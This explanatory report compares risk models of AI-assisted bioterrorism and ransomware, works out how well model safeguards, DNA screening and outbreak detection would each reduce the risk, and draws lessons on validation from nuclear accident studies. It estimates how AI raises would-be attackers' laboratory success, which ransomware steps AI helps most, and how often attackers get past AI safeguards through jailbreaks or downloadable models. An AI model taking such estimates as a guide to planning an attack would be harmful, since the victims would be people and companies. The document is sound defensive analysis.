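The AI scenario assumes that AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. The second is a randomised trial in which a panel of judges gives a satisfactory rating to attack plans that graduates wrote with AI help. In the table, an arrow marks each number that Righetti changed for this scenario, and the last row is the product of the others.

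| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
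| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The three groups add up to 0.16% a year without AI and 1.13% with it. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations with a range for each number and got 0.15% without AI (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%). The simple products are close enough to these results to be useful for testing interventions.

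The report's summary table mislabels the third row as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", when the numbers are the percentage who get through. Righetti derives them as success rates and gives PhDs the higher one because they should cope better with the obstacles. The arithmetic also supports this reading. About 120,000 people could carry out an attack today if the figures are success rates, and about 310,000 if they are failure rates, so the reported 89,000 is closer to the total for success rates.

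The report also gives three different values for the two less-trained groups: 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. The 50% is a general success rate of about 20%, adjusted upwards because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than average. Using 50% instead of 26% would raise the total only from 0.16% to 0.20% without AI, but from 1.13% to 1.95% with it.

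### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

Without AI, the PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, the graduates account for 61% and the PhDs for 21%. A measure that works only on people with little training would therefore reduce the risk only a little today, but a lot in the AI scenario.

Only part of the rise comes from effects the laboratory trial would measure. If the graduates' laboratory success goes from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the total rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumed that AI would help the other two groups in the laboratory, which brings the total to 0.68%. The rest comes from doubling the rate at which graduates and others try, on the reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. That is plausible, but no trial supports the factor of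 two, which accounts for 40% of the final figure.

The second threshold doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti expected AI to help people overcome the practical obstacles, but also expected the newcomers who reach that stage to be less capable than those who reach it today, and assumed the two effects cancel out.

The rate of attempts is the hardest parameter to estimate. Righetti started from about two cases in 30 years in which a science graduate might have pursued an epidemic weapon if the means had been available, compared them with other rare kinds of violence, and arrived at ranges spanning a factor of 100. In the simulations, the graduates' rate of attempts and their laboratory success interact strongly. Raising only their laboratory success to 10% leaves the toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their rate of attempts to one per million leaves it below 33,000,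 but raising both gives more than 100,000. Preventing either rise would therefore avoid at least two-thirds of those deaths.

Righetti estimates expected deaths at 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion a year. But the 2,000 is the median of the simulations, and weighing a safeguard's cost against its benefit requires the mean. If the results are roughly lognormal, the reported ranges imply means about four times the medians, both with and without AI.

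A third threshold, at which AI helps to identify more dangerous viruses, raises the chance of an epidemic only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%. But it raises yearly deaths from 14,000 to 52,000, mostly because the assumed toll of an epidemic rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. An analyst who compared interventions only by the probability of an epidemic would miss nearly all of the increase in deaths.

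Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% a year (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). For the six experts alone, it rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. A perfect safeguard would remove 67% of the risk if the rise is threefold and 86% if it is sevenfold. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they answered, so their broad agreement with it is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. They also disagreed with one another on several parameters, for which some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap.

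### A safeguard, a screening rule and better detection

The table of parameters can show how three kinds of intervention would work, but the size of each effect below is invented:

- A model safeguard blocks half of the help that AI gives in the laboratory. Success falls from 40% to 30% for PhDs, from 11% to 6% for graduates and from 1% to 0.55% for others.
- A rule that companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA makes the practical obstacles harder. It halves the success rate of the two less-trained groups but lowers the PhDs' rate by only a fifth, since Righetti expects screening to hinder them less.
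- Faster detection of outbreaks gives health authorities more time to contain a release. Righetti bases the 20% for an epidemic partly on an 80% chance that a suitable virus spreads once somebody releases it. Here that 80% falls to 60%.

| Measure | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without AI | With AI | Reduction with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.13% | – |
| Model safeguard | 0.16% | 0.66% | 41% |
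| Screening rule | 0.11% | 0.63% | 44% |
| Faster outbreak detection | 0.12% | 0.85% | 25% |

The safeguard can only remove the risk that AI adds, so it has no effect in the column without AI, and even a perfect safeguard would leave the baseline risk. Screening removes 28% of the risk without AI and 44% with it, because AI shifts the risk towards the people whom screening hinders most. Outbreak detection removes a quarter of the risk in both cases, whoever the attacker is. Better police work would act on the same parameter as screening, so an analyst would have to split that parameter to compare the two.

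Screening's narrow lead over the safeguard means very little. The safeguard would match screening if it blocked 53% of the laboratory help instead of 50%. It would also do better if would-be attackers lost interest when AI stopped being useful. If half the rise in attempts also disappeared, the total with the safeguard would be 0.54%.

The order also depends on how often capable PhDs would try, which Righetti puts at between 0.03 and 3 per million a year. Above about 1.1 per million, the safeguard removes more risk than the screening rule, because the rule has less effect on PhDs. At 3 per million, the safeguard removes 31% of the total and screening removes 28%, hardly more than outbreak detection does. On these assumptions, we can't tell which of the two measures is better without knowing more about the motives of a very small number of people.

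Together, the safeguard and the screening rule would lower the total to 0.38%, which is still more than twice the level without AI.

A safeguard can help just by making an attack take longer. Righetti estimated that, of people who would spend at least a month on an attack, 32% would keep going for at least three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. Roughly half give up each time the effort doubles, so a safeguard that stretched three months of work to six would stop about half of those who would otherwise have finished. It would be less effective against the most determined people. Based on the median answers in an earlier survey, people who would spend at least a year account for 63% of the graduates' current chance of success.

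### Asking for the effect of safeguards directly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the epidemic study in which 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the total risk without building an event tree. They considered a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. This definition covers more kinds of actor than Righetti's model but requires more deaths.

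| What the experts had to suppose | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

On these medians, the two measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or 89%. In the illustration based on Righetti's parameters, a safeguard and a screening rule together removed 77% of the addition. The experts' medians therefore imply a somewhat larger reduction than those invented figures do, although the difference between two medians may not equal the median of the differences each expert would give.

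The 0.4% estimate assumes both measures are in place, so readers can't tell from it which one reduces risk more. If each divided the added risk by the same factor, either one alone would leave the total at about 0.6%. The total with both would also be 0.4% if one measure produced nearly all of the reduction and the other almost none. Anyone choosing between them needs an estimate for each measure alone as well as the estimate for both.

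Both measures are also broader than their short names suggest. The safeguard assumed that developers keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download and modify them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. One company's filters would achieve less, since attackers could use another company's model. The screening measure was a legal requirement in the major economies for DNA suppliers to check both customers and orders. The experts' 0.4% depends on this requirement, but supporters were still calling for such a law in June 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI were among those who signed an open letter asking for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

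The experts estimated a slightly higher risk if AI passed a written test than if half of non-experts could make a virus, although the second condition is much closer to an actual attack. They may have taken a pass in early 2026 as a sign that AI was also advancing quickly in other ways, so the 1.5% may not reflect that capability alone.

One of these conditions had been met before the study appeared. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in a test in April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers then imply a risk for 2028 of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Some experts might decide that the test was easier than it looked instead of raising their estimates. The participants' mistake about the date is a reason to doubt their forecasts of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to doubt their judgement of screening or of how epidemics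 spread.

The experts' estimate rises fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.25%, while Righetti's rises sevenfold, even though the experts had to imagine half of non-experts succeeding and Righetti's figure assumes only 11% of graduates do. Comparing these ratios is misleading because the experts' baseline includes routes that have nothing to do with novices. Raising the graduates' laboratory success to 50% in Righetti's model, with no other change, adds 1.5 percentage points, compared with the experts' 0.95. Those additions are fairly close, given how much the methods differ and that they define an epidemic differently.

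*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, allows a second comparison. The forecasters' estimates of the biological risk moved closer together after they saw one another's answers and the results of the laboratory trial with novices, which had found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. If a future repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely. In Righetti's model, multiplying laboratory success by five for both less-trained groups raises the total from 0.16% to 0.33%, which is also about double. By both estimates, a safeguard that prevented a fivefold uplift would halve the risk, and much of what remained would come from people who didn't need AI's help.

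### A ransomware attack in steps

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyber attacks and had nine cyber security experts estimate one of them in full. In that model, a criminal group breaks into a small company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands payment. The group is fairly capable, at the third of five skill levels that run from hobbyists to the best-equipped states. Language models supplied the estimates for the other scenarios.

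The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. Murray and colleagues asked for one probability per tactic, even when an attacker must use it several times. This is simpler for the experts, but it hides the fact that a method that has worked once will probably work again.

The baseline describes a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. Murray and colleagues assembled it from case studies, reports by security companies and official statistics, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and an expert reviewed every value. They then compared it with the best AI agents of late 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

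The steps that stop attackers most often, measured by normalised surprisal, change as AI improves. Without AI, attackers have more trouble with privilege escalation (gaining greater control over a machine they have entered) than with lateral movement (spreading to other machines on the network). With the AI of late 2025, lateral movement is the harder of the two. Initial access, or getting in at all, is the second-hardest step in both cases. With the hypothetical AI, it becomes less of an obstacle relative to the other two.

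A Shapley analysis, which divides the increase in the chance of success among the steps, fits this pattern. Easier privilege escalation accounts for most of the gain from late-2025 AI, and lateral movement contributes little. For the hypothetical AI, the gains are spread more evenly across the steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of success at privilege escalation from 40% to 70%, and at lateral movement from 50% to 55%. The chance of completing both rises from 20% to 38.5%. A safeguard that removed AI's help with privilege escalation would lower it to 22%, while one that removed the help with lateral movement would lower it only to 35%. Developers of AI models should therefore concentrate on privilege escalation. The company under attack can also make a step harder than it was before AI. Dividing its network into separate sections might halve the chance of lateral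 movement, which would halve the overall chance to 19%, even though AI has hardly affected that step. The step where AI helps most is thus the natural target for a model safeguard, but not necessarily for a defence that works on every attacker.

The chance of success is only one of the four factors in the model. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success also contributed to the increase in harm across the nine scenarios, and that no single factor explained most of it. The experts disagreed far more about these open-ended quantities than about probabilities, and their estimates of uplift varied more when the benchmark task was harder. A ranking of steps within the attack is therefore more reliable than, for example, a comparison between a measure that blocks one step and a measure that deters criminals from starting.

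Seven of the nine scenarios showed more harm with the AI of late 2025 than at the baseline, and the figures were significantly higher again for the hypothetical AI. All of the scenarios assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or modified a model that anyone can download. The results are therefore estimates for unprotected AI. To account for a safeguard, an analyst would have to include the share of attackers for whom it keeps harm at the baseline level. If unprotected AI triples the harm and a safeguard works on 60% of otherwise similar attackers, the harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 times the baseline. The safeguard removes 60% of the increase, which is 40% of the total harm.

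The simulation also treats the factors as independent once the level of AI is fixed. This matters most when someone uses the model to test a defence. If a defence halves the chance of success, the model halves the damage and leaves the number of attempts unchanged. Real criminals who earned half as much per attempt might give up, in which case the defence would reduce damage by more than the model shows. If they instead made twice as many attempts to keep up their income, the damage would not fall at all. Righetti allowed for such a link by doubling the rate of attempts by hand.

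The models also keep defences fixed while AI improves. Small companies may adopt AI-assisted defences later than criminals adopt AI-assisted attacks, so the static figure could be about right for a year or two and too high after that.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they have not yet compared the models with real incidents. This comparison is possible for ransomware, because there are enough attacks every year to show whether the predicted changes are happening. There is no comparable record for checking the epidemic estimates.

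## Judging a finished analysis

Nuclear power has the longest record of event-tree estimates that people can compare with what happened afterwards. Analysts finished the first large study in 1975, and five power reactors have had serious meltdowns since.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely. Earlier estimates of how likely they were had been "wildly inconsistent", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission therefore paid for the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian, says the work took three years and cost $3 million.

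Rasmussen's team drew event trees from starting events such as a broken pipe, and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They then calculated the deaths, illness and contaminated land that a release of radioactivity would cause. They studied two plants in detail and extended the results to 100 reactors. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five.

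The NRC, which took over as regulator in 1975, published the study with much more confidence than that range justified. In its press release, the agency claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

After critics attacked the calculations, the NRC in 1977 appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including earlier critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that its error ranges were much too narrow. Lewis told an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer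 Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that it was "exactly right" to say the findings might be correct without anyone being able to measure whether they were.

Lewis and colleagues criticized the study's estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail to shut down a reactor. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion tries. If 1% of single failures disable all three rods, the figure is one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The ordinary mean is one in two million, 500 times as high. They thought the choice between the two means was arbitrary and the figure of one in a trillion absurdly low.

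They preferred an NRC staff estimate based on a real failure. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the whole shutdown system out of order. One such failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a failure goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system is out of order for 0.0015 × 2/52 = 0.00006 of the time. That is also the probability that it fails when a reactor needs it, and is four to five times the study's estimate.

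The NRC accepted the criticism. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. Staff could still use the numbers to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for a decision.

### What Three Mile Island showed

Ten weeks later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant stuck open, operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. WASH-1400 had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding. The study's ranking of dangers had therefore identified the right problem, and regulators took up the method again after the accident.

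The accident was a weaker test of the frequencies. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, and *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study's probability for a release that small. But if core melts happen once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years is only 2%. At five times that rate, the top of the study's range, the chance is about 10%. One accident therefore suggests the estimate was too low but doesn't prove it.

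*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. If that applied to core melts, the chance of one by March 1979 would have been below 0.2%. It also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The study's defenders and critics disagreed less about the width of the range than about the risk itself.

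### Predictions and accidents since 1979

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. The accidents counted in the table are those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), where three reactors melted down.

| What counts as an event | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Compared with one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
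| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times |
| Reactors damaged worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times |

All three rates are higher than the prediction but within its factor of five. If the true rate were one in 20,000, there would be an 8% chance of three or more accidents in this time. The 95% range for three accidents runs from one in 32,000 to one in 2,300. The record isn't enough to settle a dispute about a factor of three, but it is enough to refute much lower estimates. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of three accidents would be about one in a million.

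People disagree about whether the comparison is fair. Defenders of the predictions object that the study covered American light-water reactors, and that Chernobyl's design was quite different. They add that operators fixed many of the weaknesses each accident revealed, so the old rate overstates today's risk. Critics reply that several smaller reactors had partial meltdowns before 1979, and that counting those would make the record look worse.

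The objection about Chernobyl is a good one if the aim is to test WASH-1400, but it doesn't apply to Fukushima, where two of the three reactors that melted belonged to the same design series as one of the study's two plants. An earthquake and a tsunami caused that accident. WASH-1400 had treated earthquakes as a negligible part of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had said they were unconvinced by this.

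Leaving out accidents whose causes have since been fixed is reasonable when making a forecast, but not when judging an old one. Engineers try to fix the cause of every accident, so anyone who leaves out the accidents with known remedies will always count close to zero.

### Separate teams, same plant

Another way to test an analysis is to have someone else repeat it. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra asked 15 teams to estimate the chance of human error in the same tasks at a German reactor. Their estimates differed by orders of magnitude, even among teams using the same method. Around 2000, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store in a project called ASSURANCE, and their estimates of how often some releases would happen also differed by orders of magnitude. In both exercises, much of the spread came from how the teams understood and modelled the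 problem, before they looked up any failure rates.

In 1989 the NRC published a draft of NUREG-1150, a risk study of five nuclear plants that succeeded WASH-1400, and ordered a peer review because so much depended on the study's credibility. For earthquakes, the analysts used hazard estimates from two groups of experts. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, they calculated core damage about once in 13,000 years with one set of estimates and about once in 320,000 years with the other, a 25-fold difference.

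This disagreement also affected the ranking. Failures inside the plant were expected to damage the core about once in 220,000 years. Earthquakes were by far the larger danger under the first set of estimates, but a somewhat smaller danger than internal failures under the second. A manager choosing between stronger supports and more reliable pumps would have needed to know which group to believe.

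### Seven checks, in order

A reviewer can save time by checking the tree before the numbers, because a ranking that stays the same in every simulation is worth little if the tree omits a major route to catastrophe. The nuclear record has an example for each check.

1. End state. Ask whether two people would classify the same accident in the same way. The sign of failure is a count that changes with the reader. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island but stayed inside its steel vessel, so a strict definition of a core melt might exclude it and leave the American record at zero.

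2. Omitted routes. Look for a way to reach the end state that skips a condition, and for real near misses that fit none of the branches. A warning sign is a whole class of events that the analyst has called negligible without a convincing calculation, as with earthquakes and fires. No tree can be complete, so Lewis and colleagues asked only whether an omission would at least double the total risk.

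3. What each branch is conditional on. Complete the phrase "given that" for every number. The check has failed if the data come from cases that never reached that fork. WASH-1400 took some failure rates from ordinary industrial equipment and applied them to parts that would have to work in the extreme conditions of a reactor accident.

4. Dependence. Recalculate with the safeguards failing together. Be suspicious of any product far smaller than a rate anyone could measure, such as one in a trillion for the control rods.

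5. Adaptation. List everyone who would react, and see whether the tree includes their reactions. If people's choices have the same probabilities before and after an intervention, the analyst has probably left them out. The missing reaction can also be helpful. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of its safety equipment, and the crew improvised a way to keep the core cool. WASH-1400 gave no credit for that kind of improvisation, which made its estimate too high.

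6. Source of each number. Label every number as a count, a test result, the output of a model or a judgement. The check fails if a reviewer can't trace a number back to its evidence, or if the range is narrower than the evidence allows. Lewis and colleagues found whole probability distributions in WASH-1400 that its analysts had derived from a few data points.

7. Stability of the ranking. Change the disputed numbers and the disputed parts of the tree, together as well as separately. If the best intervention changes within the range that experts find plausible, as at Peach Bottom, the analyst should report a tie or say which disagreement decides it.

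Reviewers can make these checks only if they can see the working. Lewis and colleagues called WASH-1400 "inscrutable" and thought this had made proper peer review very difficult. They also found that NRC staff had received so many worthless comments along with the good ones that some of the staff had developed a "siege mentality" and kept defending calculations they should have dropped.

Publishing the full working of an AI risk analysis may itself be dangerous, since a detailed description of a route to an attack could help an attacker. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop supported disclosure in tiers, with general findings for the public and detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also thought that no organisation should help a developer with a risk model and later audit it.

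### How risk models enter decisions about AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to do both systemic risk modelling (Measure 3.3) and systemic risk estimation. It specifies "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them, and experts haven't agreed on what they are. A developer could draw a few scenarios without probabilities, or build a full quantitative model, and claim to have met the standard either way. A regulator could at least use the seven checks to see what each version leaves out.

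Many rules also depend on thresholds, the points at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, concerns risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An analyst could use such an event as an end state, but would still need to know what probability is too high. A one-in-ten annual chance of the event calls for very different precautions than a one-in-a-million annual chance.

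AI companies' own risk thresholds usually describe what a model can do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds for cyber attacks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. In the versions they examined, OpenAI's "High" level included automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, and Amazon's threshold concerned significant help for a moderately skilled attacker. Meta started from outcomes instead, such as large-scale fraud. A capability can be necessary for a catastrophe without making one likely, so a capability threshold specifies only one of the conditions that a route to catastrophe requires.

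They want thresholds to be quantitative, so that developers can tell when they are approaching one, and they propose using Bayesian networks to combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences. Their example breaks AI-assisted phishing (the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money) into measurable variables. They don't propose a single number as the limit. How much risk to accept is a political choice, however good the network is.

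A developer may also have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Jackson and colleagues' workshop report describes this as a complement to risk modelling. The model provides the routes and their probabilities, and the safety case explains why these justify releasing the system. A safety case needn't cover every route or give any probabilities, so it can be convincing even if the tree behind it would fail the second check.

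### Validation without a catastrophe

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes, which have not happened and which the models are meant to help prevent. Near misses could help, as they do in nuclear safety, but Jackson and colleagues note that these are poorly documented and describe several partial substitutes.

Analysts can test how stable a model is by varying its inputs. If large changes to an input hardly affect the result, an error in that input matters less. If the same steps contribute most to the risk when different groups of experts supply the numbers, the model is at least stable. But a stable model can still be wrong. For example, WASH-1400 would have given the same low risk from earthquakes however often its analysts varied the pump failure rates.

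They can also test single branches against observed results. In the trial with laboratory novices, the planners had assumed that 40.4% of the people with AI help would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. A tree with the planners' figure on that branch would have put the probability at almost eight times the observed rate. The comparison has to come before anyone updates the tree with the trial's result, since a model will match data already in it.

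Validating one branch leaves the rest as uncertain as before. Suppose a route has five independent branches, each uncertain by a factor of three, so that their product is uncertain by a factor of about 12. If a trial settled one branch completely, the product would still be uncertain by a factor of nine.

An analyst can also test a model by setting it to an earlier year and checking whether it reproduces the losses from past attacks. This is especially useful in cyber security, where there have been many attacks. However, reports of the same losses vary widely, and incident records often don't show whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers adopt AI without anyone noticing, the records will also stop showing what attackers can do without it. Workshop participants expected that measuring uplift might then require trials with recruited volunteers.

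The most practical suggestion is for analysts to keep a list of the model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and their confidence in it. They would review the affected assumptions whenever there was a more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result. Most participants preferred this to a fixed timetable, which could be too slow when AI is advancing quickly and wasteful when nothing has changed.

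Participants also favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Weather forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no track record on which to base such weights. Agreement among them is also weak evidence if their numbers all come from the same few experts.

### Fit for ranking, unfit for a threshold

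Two models can produce different estimates of annual damage even when the same safeguard prevents most of it in both. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue that a model may be good enough for ranking safeguards but not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. That decision requires an upper bound to compare with a threshold, but most AI risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals are closer to lower bounds.

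Suppose a rule limits the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack costing more than $1 billion to 1%. A model gives a median of 0.3% for that chance and a 90% range from 0.03% to 3%. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is 0.8%, which is under the limit, but the true figure has about a one-in-five chance of being over it. If the model's scenarios account for only half the risk, the mean for all scenarios is 1.6%, which is over the limit. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on which number the rule uses and how much of the risk the analysts left out.

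The uncertain total matters less if the developer only has to choose between two safeguards, one that removes 50% of the modelled risk and one that removes 30%. Including the half of the risk that the model misses would reverse their order only if the second safeguard removed over 20 percentage points more of that half than the first. An analyst can look for a reason to expect that, such as a type of attack that only the second safeguard blocks, without estimating all of the missing risk.
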